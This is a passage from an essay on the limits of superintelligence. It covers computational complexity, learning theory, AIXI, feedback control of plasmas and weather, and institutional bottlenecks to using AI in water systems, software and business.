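Even if the result holds up, it won't help anyone solve a real puzzle. OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant in the exponent. Dias and Lima calculate that if this constant were 3, the general algorithm would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about $10^{126}$ switches. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. They also worked out the constants in one of the proofs, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch. That proof guarantees an advantage only when the total number of switches and rules is more than a billion binary digits long. Later proofs may give better guarantees.

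Hundreds of papers used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Brunner and colleagues show that many of those results still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker assumption from 1990. That assumption is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. They also list other assumptions to use if that one is false.

A limit that rests on an unproven assumption is less secure than Turing's, which is proven. Still, some experts had expected this. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Williams says he had long been a prominent sceptic.

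### How much hardness matters in practice

The writer Ramez Naam argues that a superintelligence wouldn't pull far ahead of people, because interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. For example, suppose the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 ($\sqrt2$) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself.

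Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such an AI could copy itself and get 100%. He also thinks the general argument fails at almost every step. Complexity theory is mostly about solving the worst case exactly, which people seldom need to do.

Approximate answers are often good enough. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June researchers knew that no route could be 0.01% shorter, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years on one computer, but the proof would not have shortened a driver's trip.

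Typical cases are also much easier than the worst ones. Branwen cites a satellite-planning problem that a program turned into a puzzle with almost 20 million switches and 70 million rules, then solved in 14.5 seconds. Trying every combination of settings would have been hopeless even with 200 switches. The program succeeded because practical problems usually have a structure that rules out most combinations early. Encryption is the main exception, because people design it to have no such structure.

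These examples show that machines can give useful answers to hard problems, but they leave little for a superintelligence to improve. If existing software can plan a tour within 0.01% of the shortest, no mind can do more than 0.01% better with the same map. A superintelligence has more room to improve where the known methods give poor answers, but even there the worst cases may stay out of reach. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which a computer has checked but people were only starting to understand. The conjecture implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximation than the known methods give is NP-hard. For example, a method from 1995 splits a network into two groups with at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links between them. If the proof is right and P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee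 more.

Branwen's third reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. He estimates from ratings that the chess engine Komodo would have won about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen in 2016, and therefore about 99.8% of five-game matches. That is a large advantage, but smaller ones also grow over a match. A player who wins 60% of games wins 68% of five-game matches and about 98% of 101-game matches. This matters more in war, business and politics, where people have opponents, than in medicine. A drug that works slightly better than its rival may win the whole market, but it cures only slightly more patients.

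### How many examples a learner needs

A machine that has to learn a rule from examples faces another limit. Imagine someone who describes mushrooms by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether they have white gills, and wants to learn which are poisonous. A standard result gives a number of examples that is enough:

$$m\ge\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

- $m$ is the number of mushrooms, picked at random and correctly labelled.
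- $H$ is the set of rules that the learner considers, which has to include the right one, and $|H|$ is how many there are.
- $\varepsilon$ is the share of future mushrooms that the learner may get wrong.
- $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky sample leaves it with a worse rule than that.

A rule that is wrong about more than a share $\varepsilon$ of mushrooms has less than a $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ chance of fitting all $m$ examples, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that at least one such rule in $H$ fits them all is therefore less than $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If $m$ is large enough to bring this down to $\delta$, the learner can choose any rule that fits, with at most a $\delta$ chance that it is wrong about more than a share $\varepsilon$ of mushrooms.

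Suppose the learner considers only "and" rules, such as "poisonous if it has white gills and a ring and no smell". A rule can require each of the 20 features to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are $3^{20}$ rules, or about 3.5 billion. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, 250 examples are enough.

Now suppose that any rule is possible. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, kinds of mushroom, and each could be poisonous or safe independently of the others, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ rules. The formula then gives about 7.3 million examples, seven times the number of kinds. This is more than a learner needs, but greater intelligence would help little, because the kinds it has seen carry no information about the rest. If every kind is equally common, a learner that guesses the kinds it hasn't seen would have to see about 80% of them to be right 90% of the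 time. It can do better only by assuming in advance that some rules are more likely than others.

Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that the learner can find the rule. A learner might know how a cipher works but not its secret 128-bit key. There are $2^{128}$ possible rules, so by the same formula about 920 examples would be enough to predict an output bit well. But the fastest publicly known ways to break a good cipher take about as long as trying every key.

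### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that no method of learning yes-or-no labels, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, does better than a coin flip on unseen examples, averaged over all possible rules. For any set of examples, half of the possible rules that fit them label a given unseen mushroom poisonous and half label it safe, so every method is right half the time on average. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about searching for the best option.

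These *no-free-lunch theorems* show that every successful learner relies on assumptions that suit its world. They don't show that all learners do equally well in our world, or that people already learn nearly as well as possible, because nearly all the rules in the average are patternless, and nobody needs to learn rules like that. In the mushroom example, a full list of answers takes about a million bits, and fewer than one rule in 500,000 can be described with even 20 bits fewer.

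People's assumptions come from evolution and experience, and they suit some problems better than others. A superintelligence would also need assumptions, but it could learn them from far more problems than one person encounters.

### The ideal learner

In 2000, Marcus Hutter, a DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a theoretical agent called AIXI to show how good a learner could be with unlimited computation. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes and gives a program of $k$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-k}$, so simpler explanations count for more. It discards programs that turn out to be wrong, then picks the action with the highest expected reward according to those that remain.

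The predicting part of AIXI is Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky used in his argument about the falling apple. It learns quickly. Suppose the world follows a program of $k$ bits, and the learner always predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. After $M$ mistakes at most $2^{-M}$ is left, but the true program never loses its own $2^{-k}$. Therefore

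$$2^{-k}\le2^{-M},\quad\text{so}\quad M\le k.$$

If a program of 1,000 bits described the world, the learner would make at most 1,000 mistakes, ever.

Genewein and colleagues measure intelligence by Legg-Hutter score, and they treat AIXI, which has the highest possible score, as the endpoint of machine intelligence. But AIXI is an upper bound only on average performance. An ordinary chess program would probably beat it in their first game, because AIXI would still be learning the rules. The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments in which AIXI is tested. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI predict such bad results from trying anything new that it never learns. AIXI would also still have to wait for measurements, and it couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.

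Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need to know which programs will ever produce an output, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this in general. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of up to $l$ bits and runs each for a limited time, but the work per decision grows as $2^l$. Even a limit of 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, would require far too much computation. Any real superintelligence will have to guess which explanations are worth considering, as people do, though it could guess much better.

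### Regularities that only machines can use

The "cloud laws" that Noah Smith describes on his blog Noahpinion are patterns that people can't state as rules, and language is still the best example. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, consists of 175 billion numbers, and reading them at one per second would take more than 5,000 years. Smith expects machines to use such patterns to control things as well as predict them, even if nobody can ever teach the patterns from a textbook.

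Genetics may be another example. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGenome, which takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would affect the activity of nearby genes. Biologists know many of the short sequences that switch genes on and off, but they have no compact rule for how thousands of them act together. The AI weather models are a weaker example, because they seem to have learned shortcuts for calculating physics that people can already write down.

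A rule may also look too complex for people only because nobody has simplified it yet. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis as too much for any human to digest. Within days, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from inside the chess program AlphaZero and showed examples of them to four top grandmasters, who then solved more positions of the same kind than before. People can evidently learn some of what machines have learned, although probably not all of it.

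Smith also hopes for cloud laws in economics, but the shortage of examples there is a serious obstacle. The United States has published quarterly figures for national output since 1947, which makes about 320 quarters. By the formula above, that is enough to choose between roughly $2^{42}$ rules for predicting, say, whether a recession is coming. Specifying one of those rules takes 42 bits, about as much information as five typed characters. Large networks often learn from fewer examples than such formulas suggest, and economists also have records of millions of firms and households, but these all cover the same few recessions. Turbulence, another of Smith's guesses, looks more promising, because researchers can simulate as many examples as their computing time allows.

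## Control: when a system can be steered without being predicted

*Control* here means an agent's ability to steer a system, such as the weather, an epidemic, a plasma or an economy, towards a state the agent wants. It doesn't mean human control over AI.

Steering a system doesn't always require predicting it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather or when someone will open a window. It measures the temperature and switches the heating on whenever the room gets too cold, which engineers call *feedback*. Conversely, astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to the second but can't delay it.

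Heninger and Johnson argue that intelligence becomes much less useful in a chaotic system, because planning depends on prediction. That seems right for a fixed plan, but a controller that keeps correcting its course needs only short forecasts. *The Structure of Opacity* also notes that the best simplified description for controlling a system may differ from the best one for predicting it.

### Enough independent actions

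A system is *controllable* if the available actions are enough to take it from any state to any other. Suppose two identical rooms each have a heater, but one switch runs both. Let $x$ and $y$ be the rooms' temperatures above the outside air, $u$ the heating, and $k$ the rate at which heat leaks out. Then

$$\dot x=-kx+u,\qquad \dot y=-ky+u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \dot x-\dot y=-k(x-y).$$

The last equation doesn't include the heating, so someone at the switch can't keep one room warmer than the other, however cleverly they use it. They can choose the average temperature, but they need a second switch to control the difference as well. In 1952 the economist Jan Tinbergen made the same point about governments, which need at least as many independent policy tools as they have targets. A central bank that can only change interest rates generally can't choose both inflation and unemployment.

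In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of the study of control, described a related limit called the *law of requisite variety*. Suppose that 100 different disturbances can hit a system, and that if a controller responded to all of them in the same way, each would lead to a different outcome. A controller with 10 possible responses can't reduce the number of outcomes below 10. If there were only nine outcomes, at least 12 disturbances would have to share one, and at least two of those 12 would have to share a response. But two disturbances that get the same response must lead to different outcomes. A more intelligent controller could choose better among its responses, but it would need more than 10 responses to get below 10 outcomes.

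A controller can run out of actions even when a failure is predictable, as happened in a fusion experiment. A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller trained for DIII-D, the largest American tokamak, to avoid tearing instabilities, which break the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma. In one run, the researchers' model could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the plasma collapsed, and the controller tried to cut the power of the heating beams. But the power was already at the minimum the researchers had set. They hadn't included that minimum in the training, and a controller trained with it might have acted earlier.

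### The cost of reacting late

Feedback also has to arrive in time. A stick balanced on someone's hand falls faster the further it leans, so a small lean grows as $e^{pt}$, where $p$ is the growth rate. If a correction takes $\tau$ seconds to arrive, the lean grows by a factor of $e^{p\tau}$ before then.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that no controller can avoid this cost. Let $T(s)$ be the factor by which the system magnifies a measurement error that oscillates at frequency $s$, which may be a complex number. The delay contributes a factor of $e^{-\tau s}$, so we can write $T(s)=e^{-\tau s}R(s)$. Any controller that keeps the stick up must have $T(p)=1$, which makes $R(p)=e^{p\tau}$. A standard theorem then says that $R$ gets at least this large at the ordinary frequencies, where the delay shifts an oscillation in time without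 shrinking it. Therefore

$$\max|T|\ge e^{p\tau}.$$

For a small weight on top of a light stick of length $l$, $p=\sqrt{g/l}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The table shows the smallest worst-case amplification that any controller could achieve.

| Delay | 1 m stick | 10 cm stick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 2.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 seconds | 1.9 | 7 |
| 0.01 seconds | 1.03 | 1.1 |

Leong and Doyle give 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay and think 0.2 seconds is probably unrealistically short. At either delay, a short stick is much harder for a person to balance than a long one. In 2009, researchers in Zurich built a robot that used very fast cameras to balance an ordinary pencil.

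Better foresight wouldn't do the same for a person. The bound holds even for a controller that knows the stick's mechanics perfectly, however it turns late measurements into movements. To get below it, a superintelligence would have to react sooner, change what it measures, or change the stick. Someone who can see only the middle of a 1 m stick faces a minimum about 5.8 times higher than someone who watches the top. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, that higher minimum is about 15, which makes the long stick nearly as hard to balance as the 10 cm one.

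Epidemics also grow out of control. Suppose that infections double every three days and that new infections take 14 days to show up in hospital figures. By then, infections will have grown about 25-fold. A good model can estimate today's infections from the hospital figures, but the estimate depends on the doubling time. If infections really double every three and a half days, they have grown only 16-fold. Daily testing that cut the delay to three days would reduce the growth during the delay to twofold, which would help more than a cleverer analysis of the hospital figures.

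### Holding a plasma in place

Fusion researchers prefer tall plasmas because they hold heat better, but a tall plasma is unstable and drifts up or down. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026) gives sample growth rates of 5 to 20 per second for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, and 100 to 400 per second for DIII-D. At the DIII-D rates, a drift would grow by a factor of at least $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, during a person's delay of 0.2 seconds, but by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5 during a machine's delay of one millisecond.

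Delay limits machine-learning systems as well. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a framework that lets different learned models run together on the machine. According to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, a focused human operator responds in seconds, while PACMAN's loop typically takes about 20 milliseconds. By the formula above, a 20-millisecond delay would still mean an amplification of at least 7 at DIII-D, and about 3,000 for the fastest growth. PACMAN's designers say it is unsuitable for controlling vertical instabilities, which can disrupt the plasma in less than a millisecond.

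They used it for slower problems in five experiments. One model estimated the chance of a tearing instability. When the estimate passed 10%, one microwave source turned towards the region at risk, and at 20% a second one joined it. Detailed plasma simulations can take days or months, so they can't guide such decisions. The learned models took 0.2 to 15 milliseconds. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that the work has been published in Nuclear Fusion.

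Many of the newer controllers learn by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a numerical reward for good results. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained this way, and which commanded all the control coils of a Swiss tokamak. Seo and colleagues rewarded their controller for high plasma pressure, but only while the predicted risk of tearing stayed below a threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the run. The failed run described earlier used the most cautious threshold, 0.2, which made the controller repeatedly turn the beams down to their minimum. These were single runs, so luck may have played a part.

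Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested a learned controller on a Chinese machine in more than ten real runs. In the seven runs they analysed closely, it typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target height. It was about as accurate as the machine's standard controller, which uses a simple, long-established formula, but it used less coil voltage. Accuracy on this task seems to depend little on how sophisticated the controller is. Sophisticated controllers may improve more on the standard one for some plasma shapes, which still oscillate by about 5 centimetres under standard control.

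A more ambitious controller has so far worked only in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a network to grow a small, newly formed plasma into its full shape. In 1,024 tests, it reached the right kind of shape 86% of the time and held it to the end 58% of the time. It succeeded in nearly three quarters of tests with target currents below 300 kiloamps, but in only 28% of those above. The developers believe that many of the high-current targets are unreachable without extra heating, in which case a better controller would also fail to reach them.

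Engineers can also make the plasma easier to control. In *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak*, Nelson, Garnier and Battaglia (2024) find that the thick metal wall planned for SPARC, an American tokamak, slows the vertical instability, much as a longer stick falls more slowly. Adding steel plates would slow it by about another 25%, but when they took the whole control system into account, they found that the plates would make the plasma hardly any easier to control.

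Weak equipment and delay can be worse together than separately. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) simulates a future power plant with control coils outside the vessel. The controller worked well with a delay of one millisecond and barely worked with a lower voltage limit, but it failed with both.

### Small pushes in a chaotic system

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control a chaotic system with very small pushes. A chaotic system keeps passing close to states it could stay in forever if nothing disturbed it. Their method is to wait until the system comes near one of these states, then nudge it back each time it starts to leave.

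A simple model of an animal population shows how this works. Let $x$ be this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and let next year's be $rx(1-x)$. With $r=3.9$, the population jumps about chaotically. It would stay at 0.744 if it were exactly there, but any deviation $d$ nearly doubles each year. If a gamekeeper can change $r$ slightly by adjusting the food supply, next year's deviation is approximately

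$$-1.9\,d+0.19\,\Delta r.$$

Setting $\Delta r=10d$ makes this zero. For example, when the population is 0.005 too high, the gamekeeper raises $r$ by 0.05, or 1.3%, and the population returns almost exactly to 0.744. The gamekeeper needs to look only one year ahead, even though nobody could forecast the uncontrolled population decades ahead. Later in 1990, William Ditto and his colleagues used the method to steady a metal ribbon that was swaying chaotically in a magnetic field.

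Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because a small push can have a large effect. NASA used small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon to send ISEE-3, an old spacecraft, through the tail of a comet in 1985.

### Why nobody controls the weather

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped start computer weather forecasting, hoped to use this sensitivity. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson, von Neumann predicted around 1950 that scientists would forecast the stable parts of the weather and control the unstable parts. They would find the places where a small push would send a storm one way or another.

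But weather is far harder to steer than the gamekeeper's population. A forecasting model tracks millions of numbers, and errors can grow in many ways at once. Brute force wouldn't work either, because a mature hurricane releases heat at well over a hundred times the rate at which the world generates electricity.

To be useful, a push to the weather must be at least roughly as large as the measurement errors. The push and the errors grow at about the same rate, so if the push starts at a hundredth of their size, the forecast will fail long before the push is large enough to matter, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will help. By the horizon formula, a thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only about 20 days to a forecast, but it could make the smallest useful push a thousand times smaller. Better instruments might therefore do more for weather control than for long-range forecasting.

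It is also hard to know whether an intervention worked. Between 1961 and 1971, American aircraft seeded four hurricanes with silver iodide, and the winds sometimes fell by up to 30%. Researchers later found that unseeded hurricanes often weaken in the same way.

In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun showed that small, repeated pushes could keep Lorenz's three-equation model in one of its two patterns. Moving a hurricane would be much harder, but the result suggests that chaos alone doesn't make weather control impossible. To control the weather, a superintelligence would need very dense observations and a way to push the air in many places.

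### Systems that react to being steered

People may change their behaviour when they hear a forecast or a plan. *The Structure of Opacity* gives the examples of a market forecast that moves the market and a political forecast that changes turnout.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can often make a correct public forecast even when people react to it, by allowing for the reaction. Suppose that announcing a vote share of $p$ for a candidate makes some of her supporters stay at home, so that she gets $0.66-0.2p$. A forecaster who announces 55% will be right, because $0.66-0.2(0.55)=0.55$. But to find that number, the forecaster has to know how voters react.

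The economist Robert Lucas made a stronger objection to steering in 1976. A pattern in past data may depend on the policy of the time, so it may disappear when the government tries to use it. For example, suppose that unemployment is

$$5\%-\tfrac12(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation}).$$

If people expect 2% inflation and the government produces 6%, unemployment falls to 3%. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% but inflation stays at 6%. A superintelligence could model how people form their expectations, as Lucas recommended, but it couldn't keep surprising people who had learned what it was doing. But if people trust a central bank to keep inflation at 2%, they set wages and prices accordingly, which makes the bank's job easier.

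In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control, which is now called *Goodhart's law*. For example, in 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail, and people began to cut off the tails and let the rats go, so the number of tails no longer matched the number of rats killed. A superintelligence could check many measures at once and would be harder to fool. But it would have to make more observations of its own, because it couldn't trust the easiest measure to collect without checking it.

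Rivals react deliberately. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors by rolling a die will win as often as they lose, on average, however intelligent their opponent is. Few real contests are that simple, and people who try to be random without a die usually fall into patterns. In war or business, a superintelligence could also find moves that its rivals hadn't considered. Its advantage would be smaller against rivals with similar machines.

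### Could a superintelligence plan an economy?

The modern case for economic planning relies on feedback as well as computing power. In the 1930s Oskar Lange proposed that planners raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left unsold, as a thermostat corrects temperature, so they wouldn't have to predict demand. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that computers could calculate a detailed plan, because each product directly uses only a few others, and that planners could then correct it using shop sales. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski add in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that large companies already plan internally on the scale of some national economies.

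Chile tried something like this between 1971 and 1973. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, designed a system called Cybersyn that linked state-run factories to a control room in Santiago by telex. He knew from Ashby's law that no central office could have a response for every problem, so factories were to solve their own problems and report only those they couldn't fix in time. The telex network helped the government move supplies during a truckers' strike in 1972. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone knew whether it would improve the economy.

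The comparison with Walmart is weaker than it looks, because Walmart buys at prices that competition among other companies helps to set, and it loses money if it plans badly. A planner for a whole economy would have no outside prices and no rivals. It could run experiments to create some of the information that these provide, but, as Hayek argued, some of the most important facts emerge only when people try new things.

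People would also react to the plan. Soviet managers hid how much their factories could produce, because a good year led to a higher target for the next. Sensors and a superintelligent auditor could expose much of this, but they couldn't easily show how hard an engineer had tried to invent something. Factories and customers might also have AI systems, which would make the economy more complicated and help them game the plan. The planner's advantage over them might therefore not grow as the technology improved.

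Computation is a smaller obstacle than these, but not a trivial one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012 that the work needed to find an optimal plan can grow as roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables. If planners tracked each product in 1,000 combinations of place and date, there would be 1,000 times as many variables and about 30 billion times as much work. A good approximate plan would take far less computation.

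A superintelligence could probably manage the supply of familiar goods very well, since sales would quickly reveal its mistakes. It would find it harder to decide which new industries to build, because mistakes there may take ten years to show. Shalizi also asked what the plan should maximise, since people disagree about how much a new hospital is worth compared with cheaper food. *The Structure of Opacity* argues that a superintelligence could make such trade-offs clear, but that people would still have to provide a procedure for settling them.

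## Institutions: deciding, coordinating and carrying out

Even when people agree on what a plan should achieve, they may fail to carry it out. Engineers have known for more than a century how to supply a city with clean water, but many cities still don't have it.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls a talk in which an engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama objects that we already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, business owners don't want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. He thinks a superintelligent machine might understand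 these problems but "will have no way of overcoming them."

People have sometimes overcome institutional obstacles. In 1993 the water authority in Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, earned nothing from 72% of the water it pumped, because pipes leaked and people took water without paying. Its new director, Ek Sonn Chan, repaired the pipes, installed meters and cut off customers who didn't pay. When he tried to fit a meter at a general's house, the general held a gun to his head. Chan came back with an armed escort and disconnected the house. By 2010 the authority was losing only about 6% of its water, and it supplied most of the city around the clock. The turnaround required foreign aid and a prime minister who backed the director against powerful customers, but no new engineering.

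### What institutional capacity consists of

*Institutional capacity* is the ability of organisations and governments to decide, coordinate and carry out their decisions. The table divides it into five parts, using a water project as an example.

| Part | In a water project | What more intelligence could add | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning interests | Water sellers lose their customers | Deals that compensate the losers | Disputes over who gets how much |
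| Gathering information | Finding leaks and unpaid bills | Better use of meters and sensors | Facts that people refuse to reveal |
| Gaining consent | Voters accept higher bills | Clearer explanations | People who understand the plan and still oppose it |
| Enforcing | Cutting off those who don't pay | Faster detection of cheating | The need for someone with the power to act |
| Learning from error | Noticing that repairs don't last | Faster diagnosis | Managers who hide their mistakes |

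Better thinking can help resolve some conflicts of interest. Suppose that new pipes would save residents $10 million a year and cost the water sellers $2 million. The city could pay the sellers $3 million a year, and everyone would be better off. A clever negotiator might find this deal when nobody else had. But the city could stop paying once the pipes are laid. The sellers need a promise they can rely on, and that depends more on the courts and the city's record than on how clever the deal is.

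Other conflicts have no stable solution. Suppose three districts decide by majority vote how to divide £90 million, and each wants as much as possible. If they split it equally, two of them can vote to take £45 million each. The district left with nothing can then offer one of those two £50 million and keep £40 million. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by taking the third district's share, so even a superintelligence couldn't find a division that would survive every vote. A rule could end the argument, but the districts would first have to agree on it.

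Learning from error also depends on whether people have an incentive to report their mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a system that lets American pilots report their own mistakes in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish them for unintentional mistakes they report. The analysts who read the reports need to be good at their jobs, but they would receive few reports if pilots expected to lose their licences for reporting.

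### How institutions extend intelligence

Institutions can get in the way of intelligence, but they also let people specialise and catch each other's mistakes, so a group can reason better than any of its members. If 11 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer will be correct about 99% of the time.

In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi group AI models with markets and bureaucracies as social technologies, meaning systematic ways to reorganise relationships among people. On this view, asking whether intelligence or institutions matter more is partly a mistake, because much of what people call human intelligence already comes from institutions. For example, a city with an honest audit office finds out more about its pipes than a city of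 equally clever people without one.

### Why institutions may set the pace

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the later work of turning them into products, getting people to use those products, and changing organisations and laws to suit. They expect large economic effects to take decades, however fast the methods improve. Organisations also leave much of their know-how unwritten, so each may have to learn how to use AI by trial and error.

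Their main precedent is electricity. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity did little to raise measured productivity. A typical factory had one large steam engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, kept the shaft and saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. They also had to hire and train workers differently and give them more autonomy.

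A cleverer factory owner might not have switched to electricity much sooner, because the old buildings still worked and electricity was expensive until power stations grew. The economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, noted that fast-growing industries switched earlier because they were putting up new buildings anyway. Some of the 40-year delay was therefore due to how long factories last rather than how slowly people learn. Most companies can use AI without a new building, so the delay could be shorter this time.

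In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress today. Builders have known how to build houses for centuries, but London still has a housing crisis, which she blames on planning rules, misused environmental regulations and opposition from neighbours. She also describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a measure of success in osteoporosis trials. The science was good enough, but different companies held the data, nobody had much reason to pay for something all of them could use, and the approval process was long and opaque. A machine could have analysed the data quickly, but only after the companies shared it.

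*AI in Clinical Development*, a 2026 think-tank brief from DCRI, a research institute at Duke University, found that obstacles to implementation now hold back AI in clinical research more than technical limits do. The forum post *Heretical Thoughts on AI* discusses Eli Dourado's argument that the main barriers in some of the economy's largest sectors are regulatory, legal and social.

These examples show that intelligence isn't the binding limit everywhere, but they are a biased sample. A critic who looks for known solutions that nobody applies will find political problems and miss problems that still lack a solution, such as diseases with no known cure.

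### Evidence from software

The most detailed evidence so far comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used public activity and Microsoft's records to see when each developer started using an AI tool. They compared each developer with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

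| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17-fold |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Changes submitted for review | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Released versions | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the people who still review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. To see how strong this effect is, let $X$ be the amount of code, $H$ the human effort that goes into the next stage, and $Y$ the result. If $X$ and $H$ carry equal weight, then

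$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If code ($X$) and human effort ($H$) both start at 1, raising $X$ to 2.8 increases $Y$ by 24%. Even unlimited code would increase $Y$ by only 26% unless people also put in more effort.

The study did not assign the groups at random, although they had followed similar trends before the tools arrived. Counting releases may also understate the benefit, since a release with three times as many improvements still counts as one. But figures from four app marketplaces are consistent with the study's findings. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them. They also had no data on most of the software that companies write for themselves.

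Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a much smaller effect on coding itself. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the US and has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% figure covers programmers in general, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured people who had adopted the tools.

Reviewing code is mostly thinking, so better AI might remove this bottleneck. For now, some projects deliberately slow the flow of contributions. The blog post *The Final Bottleneck* describes a software project called Pi, which automatically closes contributions from people not marked as trusted.

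### Evidence from other companies

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

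This fits the view that organisations adapt slowly, but the evidence is weak. Respondents reported their own impressions, and the 37% figure would be the same if the companies that already benefited had gained twice as much. The companies with the largest gains had redesigned how they work instead of adding AI to existing routines. That resembles what happened with electric factories, though well-run companies may be better both at redesigning work and at benefiting from AI. McKinsey also sells advice on such redesigns.

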